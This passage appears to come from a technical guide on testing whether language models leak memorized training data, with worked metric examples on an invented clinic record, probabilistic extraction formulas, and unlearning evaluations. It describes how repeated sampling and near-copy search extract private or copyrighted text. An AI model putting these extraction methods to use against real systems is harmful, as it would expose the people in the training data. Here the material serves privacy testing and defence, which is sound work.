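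The words "intentionally or not" cover both propensity and capability. The two conditions also limit what an output filter can achieve. The EDPB accepts that output measures may make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. It also treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, and expects developers to document their threat model and who tested the model, when and how.

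In July 2026 the EDPB adopted more detailed draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It invited comments until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another with better means of identifying people. The possible attackers include rogue employees, friends and neighbors, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. A contract that forbids identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a license that bans extraction from an open model would do little by itself.

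Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person, so a low average extraction rate doesn't rule out a successful attack. But the attacker must be reasonably confident of the result. In the Board's example, a method infers one employee's salary correctly, but nobody can tell which of the inferred salaries is correct. The Board doesn't count this as a success.

The draft also suggests testing whether an inference depends on a person's data by repeating it on a version produced without their records. For a language model, that version is the retrained model. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from general knowledge.

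The UK regulator published its own expectations for developers in October 2026. They cover five topics, including personal data in models (Jameson, *Mind the gap*, 2026). In practice, neither regulator's approach makes a favorable result permanent. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, and recommends that organizations reassess the risk periodically.

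## Choosing measures of similarity to the training text

Besides a written claim of what a model must not reveal, a tester needs a rule for deciding whether a given output reveals it. Thousands of test passages produce too many outputs to read, so researchers usually score each output by its similarity to the training text. Several of the common scores come from machine translation and summarization, where one wrong word in a long sentence does little harm. These scores give little weight to the few words that matter in a private record, as Kassem's example of the changed street name showed.

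Take an invented record from a clinic: "Call Dana Reyes on 555-0142 about the biopsy on 3 May." Suppose the clinic claims that its model does not reveal patients' phone numbers, and a tester gets three outputs:

- an exact copy of the record
- the right number in words: "Call Dana Reyes on five five five oh one four two about the biopsy on 3 May."
- a wrong number: "Call Dana Reyes on 555-7398 about the biopsy on 3 May."

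The first two outputs reveal Dana's number and the third does not, although the third would be a serious leak if the claim also covered her biopsy. A suitable measure for this claim should score the first two high and the third low.

### Measures that compare strings

In the calculations below, words are separated by spaces, and capitalization and the final period don't count. The record and the wrong-number version have 11 words each, and the spelled-out version has 17.

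An exact-match test counts an output only if it is identical to the training text, so it misses outputs with even a small difference, including one caused by a mistake in the tester's copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The copy of the novel used for the test had "whe" instead of "when". Llama 2 70B wrote "when", so exact matching missed the passage, although the model reproduced the rest of it perfectly.

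The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that occurs in both texts. For both altered versions of the record, it is "about the biopsy on 3 May", or 6 words. This measure works well for long verbatim copying, but small scattered changes like those under MemFree keep it low. Testers often convert the length to a fraction, and the score then depends on the denominator. One formula in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides by the length of the shorter text, so an output consisting only of "Call Dana Reyes on" would get a perfect score.

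The longest common subsequence also keeps the words in order but allows gaps between them. It is 10 words for both altered versions, since each preserves everything except the number. Researchers abbreviate both measures as LCS, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

Levenshtein distance is the edit distance introduced earlier. A program computes it by comparing longer and longer openings of the two texts. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one and the first j words of the other, then

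D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

where c is 0 if the two latest words are the same and 1 if they differ. The wrong-number version is one substitution away from the record. The spelled-out version needs one substitution and six insertions, so its distance is 7.

BLEU, the measure used in the MemFree experiments, combines the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the training text:

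BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share for sequences of n words, and B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the training text. For the wrong-number version, the four shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives a BLEU score of 0.70. For the spelled-out version, they are 10/17, 8/16, 6/15 and 4/14, which gives 0.43. The score also depends on how the software divides the text. If it splits the phone number at the hyphen and counts the period as a word, the wrong-number version's score rises to 0.78, above the threshold of 0.75 that Ippolito and colleagues used.

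ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence of the output and the training text. Dividing its length by the length of the training text gives recall, and dividing by the length of the output gives precision. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The wrong-number version has recall, precision and F1 of 0.91. The spelled-out version has the same recall, but its extra words lower its precision to 0.59 and its F1 to 0.71.

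| Measure | Exact copy | Right number in words | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | yes | no | no |
| Longest common substring (words) | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Longest common subsequence (words) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Levenshtein distance (words) | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Levenshtein distance (characters) | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| BLEU | 1 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Reveals the phone number | yes | yes | no |

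Every string measure either ties the two altered versions or scores the harmless one as closer to the record. A tester who allowed edits to 10% of the words would report the version with the wrong number as a leak, because it changes one word in 11, or 9%, and would miss the version with the right number. A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.8 produces the same two errors. Changing the threshold can't help, because any threshold loose enough to catch the real leak also flags the harmless version.

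### Measures that compare meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or a text, with similar lists for similar meanings. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

BERTScore, which DeMem trained against, pairs each word of the training text with the most similar word in the output and averages these similarities to get recall. It computes precision the same way, starting from the words of the output. Sentence-embedding scores instead compute one embedding for each whole text and take the cosine between them. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) places ROUGE-L, BERTScore and sentence embeddings on a scale from wording to meaning. BERTScore gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases that ROUGE-L counts as differences.

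Neither score solves the problem of the wrong number. Ten of the 11 words in the version with that error also appear in the record. If identical words matched perfectly, that version would get a BERTScore of at least 10/11, or 0.91, even if the two phone numbers had no similarity. The minimum for the spelled-out version is 0.71, so BERTScore could rank the two versions correctly only if it matched the spelled-out digits to the numerals.

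Embedding models are poor at capturing numerical detail. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on finding the text with the right numerical information. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5, and with four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. The test did not use phone numbers, but the results give little reason to trust an embedding to distinguish 0142 from 7398.

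These scores can also be high when nothing has leaked. Two unrelated reminders about biopsy appointments have similar meanings, and a model that has never seen Dana's record can write such a reminder.

### Checking for the protected items

To test a claim about particular facts more directly, the tester lists the protected items in each record, such as the name, phone number, procedure and date. A program converts the items and the output to a standard form, then searches the output for each item. Item recall is the fraction of listed items that the program finds.

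The conversion is essential because a plain search for "555-0142" misses the spelled-out version. A program that turns number words into digits and removes hyphens and spaces finds that version and does not match the wrong number. If the claim covers only phone numbers, item recall is then 1, 1 and 0 for the three outputs, as it should be. If the claim covers all four items, the wrong-number version scores 3 out of 4, which is correct because it still reveals Dana's biopsy.

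Item recall detects only the forms the tester thought of. It would miss a number written backwards or in Finnish, and a sentence saying that Dana was waiting for the result of a tissue sample. Short or common items also match by accident, so "3 May" in an output is weak evidence of memorization. A full phone number beside the right name is stronger evidence because it rarely appears by chance.

Two recent papers support concentrating on the few words that carry the information. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) scores only the names and other specific details in an answer, because a model can predict the surrounding phrases even if it hasn't learned the fact. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares models with reference models trained on less of the test text, and adds up the extra log probability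 that each model gave to each token than its reference did. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of token positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total.

The same principle applies to other kinds of content, such as computer code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) runs the function the model wrote and checks whether it behaves like the one in the training data. This finds copies that comparing the text misses.

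### CoTaEval and its eight measures

Wei and colleagues built a benchmark called CoTaEval in 2024 to find out whether developers could stop a trained model from reproducing listed texts while keeping the facts in them. It is still one of the broadest comparisons of mitigations on several measures at once. They compared eight methods:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model, telling it not to reproduce copyrighted text
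- random noise added to the scores of the most likely tokens
- the MemFree filter
- R-CAD, which looks up the listed text during generation and makes the tokens it favors less likely
- four kinds of unlearning, including gradient ascent and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know"

In one set of tests, the prompt contained the whole protected text, as it might when a search tool retrieves a web page. These tests used the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, with additional runs on other models. In another set, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on CNN news articles and gave it only the opening of each article, so only this set tests what the model's weights store.

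Seven of the eight measures compare strings. Two give the length of the longest common run, in characters and in words. (The paper calls it a subsequence, but its examples show that it has to be unbroken.) Another adds up all common runs of more than three words. The other four are Levenshtein distance, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 (which counts single words in common) and MinHash (which estimates how many three-word sequences the texts share). The eighth measure is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings.

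Wei and colleagues combined the eight measures into a win rate, the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random passage and measure. In the memorization tests, the "I don't know" method had the highest win rate, at 66%. The system prompt had 54%, MemFree 25%, and the untreated model 20%. Because seven of the eight measures compare strings, a method can win most of these comparisons without changing the meaning of the output.

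The separate results for each measure are therefore more informative. Some methods reduced string overlap considerably, but none did well on semantic similarity. Every method still produced some outputs very close to the original in meaning. In one example, with the article in the prompt, MemFree cut the longest common run from 139 words to 4, but the embedding score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90.

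The article in that example was about deaths in childbirth in Peru, and MemFree's output was a different text on the same subject with some of the same facts. CoTaEval favors methods that leave such facts in the model, since copyright does not protect them, so part of the high score reflects something the benchmark was meant to reward. Part may also reflect the shared subject, but Wei and colleagues did not report what a model without access to the article would score. If the text had been a medical file, though, repeating those facts would leak private information.

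### Evaluations since CoTaEval

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) later confirmed this finding for output filters in *CopyBench*. They tested literal copying by giving models 200 words of a copyrighted novel and comparing the next 50 words with the original. For non-literal copying, they asked for an original story that began with an event from a novel, then counted the other events and characters taken from the book. MemFree cut the share of Llama 3 70B's outputs that were near-exact copies from 10.5% to 0.6%, but barely changed the share of stories with many borrowed events (6.9% to 7.2%) or several borrowed characters (15.6% to 15.5%).

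Methods that change the weights have more mixed results. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, which was trained further to follow users' requests, copied much less than the base model on all three measures (0.2% for literal copying, 1.2% for events and 4.2% for characters), but it also did worse on questions about the books. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral copied less text than its base model but more events.

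The clearest revision of CoTaEval's finding comes from *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which tested an unlearning method that CoTaEval had left out. The method, negative preference optimization, trains the model to treat the protected text as a rejected answer. After unlearning, models that had reproduced nearly every test passage exactly no longer reproduced any, and a model acting as judge rated their outputs as much less similar in style and content. They still reproduced much of the text they were supposed to keep, so unlearning had not just broken them. Semantic similarity can therefore fall along with string overlap, so CoTaEval's finding about the methods it tested does not apply to mitigations in general.

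Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the measures themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small models on facts about invented authors and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good measure should give any model from the first group a higher score than any model from the second. ROUGE ranked 79% of pairs with one model from each group correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model has to see before it completes the rest exactly, ranked 92% correctly. Lee and colleagues repeated the test and got 72% for ROUGE and 89% for extraction strength. ROUGE did poorly partly because a model can match the unimportant words of an answer and get the fact wrong, as in the wrong-number version of Dana's record.

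### Setting a threshold

Most measures give a number, so the tester has to decide what score counts as a leak. Published thresholds differ widely. Chen and colleagues counted a copy when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.8, whereas *Anchored Decoding* (2026) used 0.4. The threshold has to be above zero because any two fluent texts on a subject share some words. In the tests of *Apertus*, even unrelated books had a ROUGE-L of about 0.18.

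A tester can get a suitable threshold from matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that were not in the training data. The model continues each control text from its opening, and the tester measures how similar each continuation is to the real one. If only one control in a hundred exceeds 0.35, that is a reasonable starting threshold. The tester should then read pairs of generated and real continuations that score just above and below it, and fix the threshold before looking at the treated model's results. A tester who sees those results first could easily settle on the value that makes the mitigation look best.

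Control texts should also be about as long as the protected ones. In a 50-token passage, allowing five edits accommodates small differences in punctuation, but five edits may also be enough to replace a whole phone number. Very short texts can score high by accident. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that several outputs with unusually high overlap came from documents of around 75 words and, on inspection, only shared a topic with the original.

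Even sensible similarity thresholds miss real copies. Cooper and colleagues compared two of them on 6,152 passages from *Winnie the Pooh*, using Llama 2 70B. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a close enough copy. With a limit of five token edits they found 895 such passages, and with a BLEU score of at least 0.75 they found 1,012. The edit limit missed 123 passages that BLEU caught, and BLEU missed 6 that the edit limit caught.

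The researchers read the outputs that only one rule had flagged and found that all were nearly identical to the book. The edit limit missed copies with different line breaks or punctuation, which can change many tokens. BLEU missed copies with small changes to the book's made-up words. Neither rule flagged any of 10,457 passages from a control book, so in this case the tester could safely count a passage if either rule flagged it.

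### Why averages hide leaks

Suppose one mitigation leaves 990 of 1,000 records with a similarity of 0.15 and the other ten with a similarity of 1, for an average of 0.16. A second mitigation leaves every record at 0.20. The first has the better average, but it exposes ten people completely.

A mean similarity score can mislead because real results are often split between outputs with little copying and outputs with a lot. Chen and colleagues found that most outputs had low ROUGE-L scores and a few had very high ones, so they reported the share above a threshold instead of the mean. System prompts in CoTaEval produced an even sharper split. In one printed example, the instruction made the model refuse, and the longest common run fell from 123 words to none. In another, the model copied the same 154 words as before despite the instruction.

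A report should show the whole distribution of similarity scores before and after the mitigation, the share of records above the threshold, and the highest scores. It should also say whether the same records score highest both times, because a mitigation may protect most people while consistently failing a few. It should count refusals separately, because they lower every similarity score without showing whether the weights still hold the training text.

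### Human and model judges

Human readers can recognize leaks that no formula detects, such as the sentence about Dana's tissue sample, and can tell when a high score comes from a list of common phrases. But a reader who has just seen the original may read its details into a vague output. Mixing in outputs for control texts, without telling readers which are which, helps reduce this bias.

Language models can judge far more outputs than people can, but they make mistakes. Chen and colleagues used one to decide whether a story contained a given event from a novel, then had people check a sample. The model found 87% of the events that the people found, but only 68% of the events it reported were there. Almost a third of its positive answers were wrong, so the change from 6.9% to 7.2% under MemFree means little. A judge that has trouble with numbers could also accept a wrong phone number, so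 it is better to check exact items with a program. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the test discloses the private records to that company.

### Keeping one measure out of the developers' hands

A fall in the target metric is weak evidence for a mitigation built to lower it, so at least one measure should be fully held out from the design. Besides the training objective, this rules out any measure the developers used to choose between versions or to decide how long to train, as with SacreBLEU in the DeMem experiments. CoTaEval had no fully held-out similarity measure, because Wei and colleagues chose the settings for each unlearning method by looking for the largest fall in similarity that left the model reasonably useful.

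The held-out measure should also differ in kind from the target. If a mitigation was tuned on BLEU, a good ROUGE-L score adds little, because both depend on matching the same words in the same order. Dropping a measure because it usually agrees with another is also risky. Chen and colleagues left out an embedding score because it correlated closely with ROUGE-L. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary models, but a mitigation that replaces words with synonyms could lower ROUGE-L and hardly change the embedding score. For Dana's record, a developer who tuned on ROUGE-L could hold out item recall, using a list of number formats they have not seen.

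Dorna and colleagues show how much a held-out measure can change the verdict on an unlearning method. They tried 27 settings for each of eight methods and judged them by how much the model forgot and how useful it remained. They kept the privacy tests out of this search, partly because those tests need a model retrained without the text to be forgotten. The method with the best forgetting score, 0.97 out of 1, then had the worst privacy score, 0.003. It had overshot, since the retrained model scored only 0.31 for forgetting. The method's model treated the forgotten text so differently from a model that had never seen it that the difference could be used to identify the text.

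Dorna and colleagues also note that the field has no standard for which measures to use in tuning and which to reserve for the final evaluation. Until there is one, the tester can specify in advance which measures serve each purpose and have someone other than the developer run the held-out measure. A held-out measure works only once, because if the developers respond to a bad result by adjusting the mitigation until the score improves, they have tuned to that measure and need a new one to test the next version.

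## Measuring the probability of a leak over many samples

A similarity measure scores one output at a time, and most evaluations of mitigations generate that output by greedy decoding. One uncertain token can make greedy decoding miss a passage, so a mitigation can pass such a test by changing very little. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token suffix. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 49 tokens and 0.55 to the remaining one, where the next most likely token has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time.

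A developer then applies a mitigation that changes only the weak position, lowering the true token's probability to 0.45 and raising the rival's to 0.50. Greedy decoding now never produces the suffix, so the passage no longer counts as extracted. But a single sample still contains the whole suffix with probability 0.45 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.275, compared with 0.336 before the mitigation.

### From one sample to many

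If a single sample produces the text with probability p, all of n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

P(at least one leak in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.275, ten samples produce the suffix with a probability of 96%. To find how many samples an attacker needs for a chosen chance q of success, the formula can be turned around:

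n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

The phone number mentioned earlier appears in one sample per thousand, so 693 samples give an even chance of a leak. For 10,000 samples to have at most a 1% chance of producing the number, p has to be below about one in a million.

A tester who can read the token probabilities can compute p, the probability that the model generates the true suffix after the prefix, without drawing any samples. The tester feeds the model the prefix and suffix together and multiplies the probabilities of the suffix tokens. This is called teacher forcing. If the service uses top-k sampling, the tester keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 before multiplying. If any suffix token is outside the top k, p is zero. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*,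 point out that teacher forcing is faster than greedy generation because the model processes all positions at once instead of one after another.

### Probabilistic discoverable extraction

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues built this calculation into the standard extraction test. They count a passage as extractable if the probability that n samples from its prefix produce the exact suffix at least once reaches a chosen threshold. To check the calculation, they drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't write from left to right, by multiplying the token probabilities in the order the model fills in the tokens.

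The main experiments used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in the Pile, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Sampling was top-k with k = 40. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited samples, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. In one example, greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens and then diverged, because the true next token was only the second most probable. Sampling produced the full suffix 16.2% of the time.

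Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user is likely to see. If a passage counts as extracted only when the chance of extracting it is at least 50%, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples per passage to match the greedy extraction rate. At a 99.9% threshold, it needed more than 169. A service that strictly limits repeated queries may therefore leak less than its greedy score suggests.

The most worrying result for judging mitigations is that greedy decoding and the probabilistic test ranked two models in opposite orders. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under the probabilistic test at every number of samples. Comparing a model before and after a mitigation by greedy decoding could similarly show a drop in leakage when it had risen, or a rise when it had dropped.

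Enough attempts might produce a text by luck, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on emails that Pythia had not seen. They counted an email if the samples had at least a 10% chance of including it. Almost none of the unseen emails met that threshold until the number of samples passed 50,000. Even with far more samples, fewer than 1% met it, compared with more than 5% of the training emails.

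Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that the usual extraction rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14 for an attacker who prompts 30 times per passage. In most of their tests, random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 20 samples. Averages were a poor guide to individual passages. Longer prompts extracted more on average, but 33% to 42% of the passages were easier to extract with a shorter prompt.

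### Adding up the near copies

Like an exact-match score, the probability of an exact copy misses near copies, such as those that passed the MemFree filter. A better measure is the near-verbatim probability, the total probability of all continuations within a stated distance of the true suffix. In their test on *Winnie the Pooh*, Cooper and colleagues set the distance at five token edits and the minimum total probability at 0.1%.

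Teacher forcing can't compute the total probability of near copies, because it needs a separate calculation for each version of the suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions differ from a 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. If the total probability is 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one near copy. Reliably estimating a total of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage, which would yield around 100 near copies.

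Cooper and colleagues' solution is decoding-constrained beam search, which explores only the most probable continuations:

1. The model reads the prefix and computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. The search extends each partial continuation it has kept by each of the 40 most probable next tokens, and computes the exact probability of every result under top-k sampling.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable results, discards the others, and repeats the second step.
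4. At the 50th token it discards nothing, which leaves up to 800 complete continuations.
5. The tester picks out those within five edits of the true suffix and adds up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability because each continuation in it is different and has an exact probability, so adding any near copies that the search missed could only raise the total. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it found 89% of the probability that Cooper and colleagues estimated from 10,000 samples.

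The method works because most tokens in a memorized passage must be the model's first choice. For 50 tokens to have a joint probability of 0.1%, the geometric mean of their probabilities must be about 0.87. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so the passage can contain no more than nine such tokens. A variant of the search drops any partial continuation that can no longer end within five edits, which leaves room for others.

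Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table gives the share of passages counted as extracted under each method.

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Measuring probabilities and including near copies revealed about four times as many passages as the standard test. Rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia articles written after the model was trained. This supports the 0.1% threshold here, though Cooper and colleagues have since proposed calibrating it on matched controls.

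With *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, counting near copies added 1,606 passages that the exact-copy probability did not identify. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, so no number of samples would have produced it. Near copies were still often likely, and their combined probability for a passage averaged 8.6% and reached 86%. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing the passage with different spacing around a dash.

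Counting near copies adds less to the probability of a leak when the item is short. Tiwari and Suh tested names of four tokens with top-k sampling, and for at least 85% of them, versions with one or two wrong tokens were no more probable than the exact name. After a wrong token, the model has very few tokens left in which to return to the name. A near copy of a phone number is usually a wrong number, so the exact probability of the number in each format it might appear in is more useful than a total that includes near copies.

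A lower bound can prove that a passage still leaks, but a bound of zero doesn't prove that it is safe. A mitigation might spread the probability over so many variants that the search discards all of them, even though their total probability remains high. If the bound falls sharply after a mitigation, the tester should therefore also draw ordinary samples for some passages.

### Unlearned models under repeated sampling

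*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) sampled repeatedly from a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model could no longer answer questions about the books, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the samples could not rule out a leak probability above 10%.

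Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k samples. If each output simply counts as a leak or not, this is the chance of at least one leak. They drew 200 outputs per question and averaged over every possible selection of k, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k outputs once. If c of the n outputs leak, the estimate for a question is

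leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n.

One of their tests used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. The models had to forget 20 of the authors, and a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true answer. The table shows the share of the 400 questions about these 20 authors that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the protected text with ordinary training on the rest. NPO is the negative preference optimization described earlier, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it.

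| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample | Best of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |

For NPO, 128 samples revealed almost four times as many answers as greedy decoding. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearning gives only an "illusion of forgetting". But the retrained model, which had never seen the 20 authors, also went from giving 8.3% of the answers under greedy decoding to 62.2% with 128 samples. Many of the answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess in 128 tries. NPO's lead over the retrained model hardly changed, from 11 percentage points under greedy decoding to 12 with 128 samples, and GradDiff's stayed at 21. BLUR-NPO ended up below the retrained model. So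 greedy decoding greatly understated how often correct answers appear, but in this experiment it didn't understate how much training on the authors contributed to them.

The totals can still hide real leaks, because guessable questions outnumber the others. One question asked for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv. The most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model was the true name, Moshe Ben-David, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was still Amos Golan. A tester should compare the two models question by question and look most closely at answers that are hard to guess.

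Averages over samples are also misleading. The NPO model gave no correct greedy answer to 81% of the questions, but it answered these correctly in 10.7% of samples. On the other 19%, its rate of correct answers fell from 100% with greedy decoding to 62.4% with sampling. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the average barely moved even though many questions that had seemed safe began to leak.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, leaked only 4.1% of the answers in 128 samples. RULE repeatedly samples from the model, finds the outputs that leak, and trains the model against them. It finds these outputs with the same kind of score later used to evaluate the model, so the 4.1% is a result on a metric that RULE targets during training. This leak rate is also far below the retrained model's 62.2%, so the model trained with RULE avoids answers that it should sometimes guess.

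*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tested newer methods on news articles. One method, SURE, reduced the score for copying the articles from 56.3 to 0. Its score for answering questions about them was 38.7 for a single output but 88.7 for the best of 64 samples, close to the original model's 96.4. The results don't include a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 88.7 comes from guessing.

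The sampling settings matter as much as the number of samples. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. In the TOFU tests, leakage stayed almost constant from 1 to 128 samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. At that limit, the model often has only one token to choose from, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. Leakage rose clearly when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. If users can change these settings, testing only the service's defaults is not enough.

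### When the tester sees only outputs

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so an outside tester has to sample and count. Three leaks in 1,000 samples suggest a probability of 0.3%, but the true value could be higher. Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical upper limit for such counts, which in this case is about 0.8% at 95% confidence. If none of n samples leaks, the limit is

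1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean samples therefore show only that the probability is below about 1%. To support the earlier claim that 10,000 samples have at most a 1% chance of producing a phone number, the tester would need about 3 million clean samples for that one prompt. Auditing many records takes even more samples per record. If the tester calculates 1,000 separate limits at 95% confidence, up to 50 can be expected to be wrong. For all 1,000 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly three times as many samples for each record.

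Graded similarity scores need more samples than yes-or-no checks. Scholten and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance that an output scores above any chosen threshold. With 1,024 samples, this limit can't fall below about 3.8%, even if every output scores zero. Counting leaks under one definition fixed in advance would give a limit of 0.3% for the same outputs.

A tester cannot estimate a probability far smaller than one divided by the number of samples from the samples alone. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Extrapolation may help with the related problem of estimating risk across many different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of an unwanted output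 among a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. They used this pattern to forecast behavior over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their examples were dangerous chemical instructions and power-seeking actions, so a tester would have to check that the pattern also holds for memorized text.

The tester can also choose a shorter target. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) hides one surprising word in a passage and asks the model to fill it in, which requires only the model's answer. A second model, ideally one that hasn't memorized the passage, helps select words that are hard to guess. A single word is much more likely to appear in a few hundred samples than a 50-token suffix, so this test can detect memorization too weak for full extraction. However, a correct answer shows less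 than full extraction would, because it reveals one word to somebody who already has the rest of the passage.

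## Telling memorization from a good guess

A model can fill in a hidden word because it has memorized the passage or because the word is easy to guess. Longer outputs are ambiguous in the same way. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat texts word for word, it reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen, because every prompt contained the answer. A tester can't tell much from a leak rate without knowing how often the same test succeeds on comparable text from outside the training data.

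### A headline figure without a baseline

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books in commercial models, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of an excerpt, generated 100 versions of the excerpt, and compared them all with the whole book. They counted any run of five matching words as memorized.

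In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) considers this measurement invalid. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily appear in that much fiction by chance. The summaries also supplied characters, events and some of the original wording. The researchers discounted five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through a summary.

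The study did not apply the test to books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is guesswork. Cooper does accept its other main result, unbroken copies of up to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

### Matched controls and the conformal test

For a good baseline, the tester has to choose the control texts by the same rule as the protected texts, so that they share a source, format and length. The tester also has to run exactly the same test on both. Anything that makes a protected text easy to produce without memorization, such as a stock phrase or a clue in the prompt, then raises the control scores too.

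This also works for prompts found by automated search. Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. An earlier paper had treated a prompt shorter than the text it produces as a sign of memorization. But the same search also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

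Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a conformal test, which gets its error rate from the ranking of the scores alone. The score can be any measure of how easily the model produces a text, such as its generation probability. With N controls, the p-value of a text s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means almost no unseen text scores as high as s. The tester chooses a false-positive rate α before looking at any scores and concludes that the model memorized s if p(s) is at most α.

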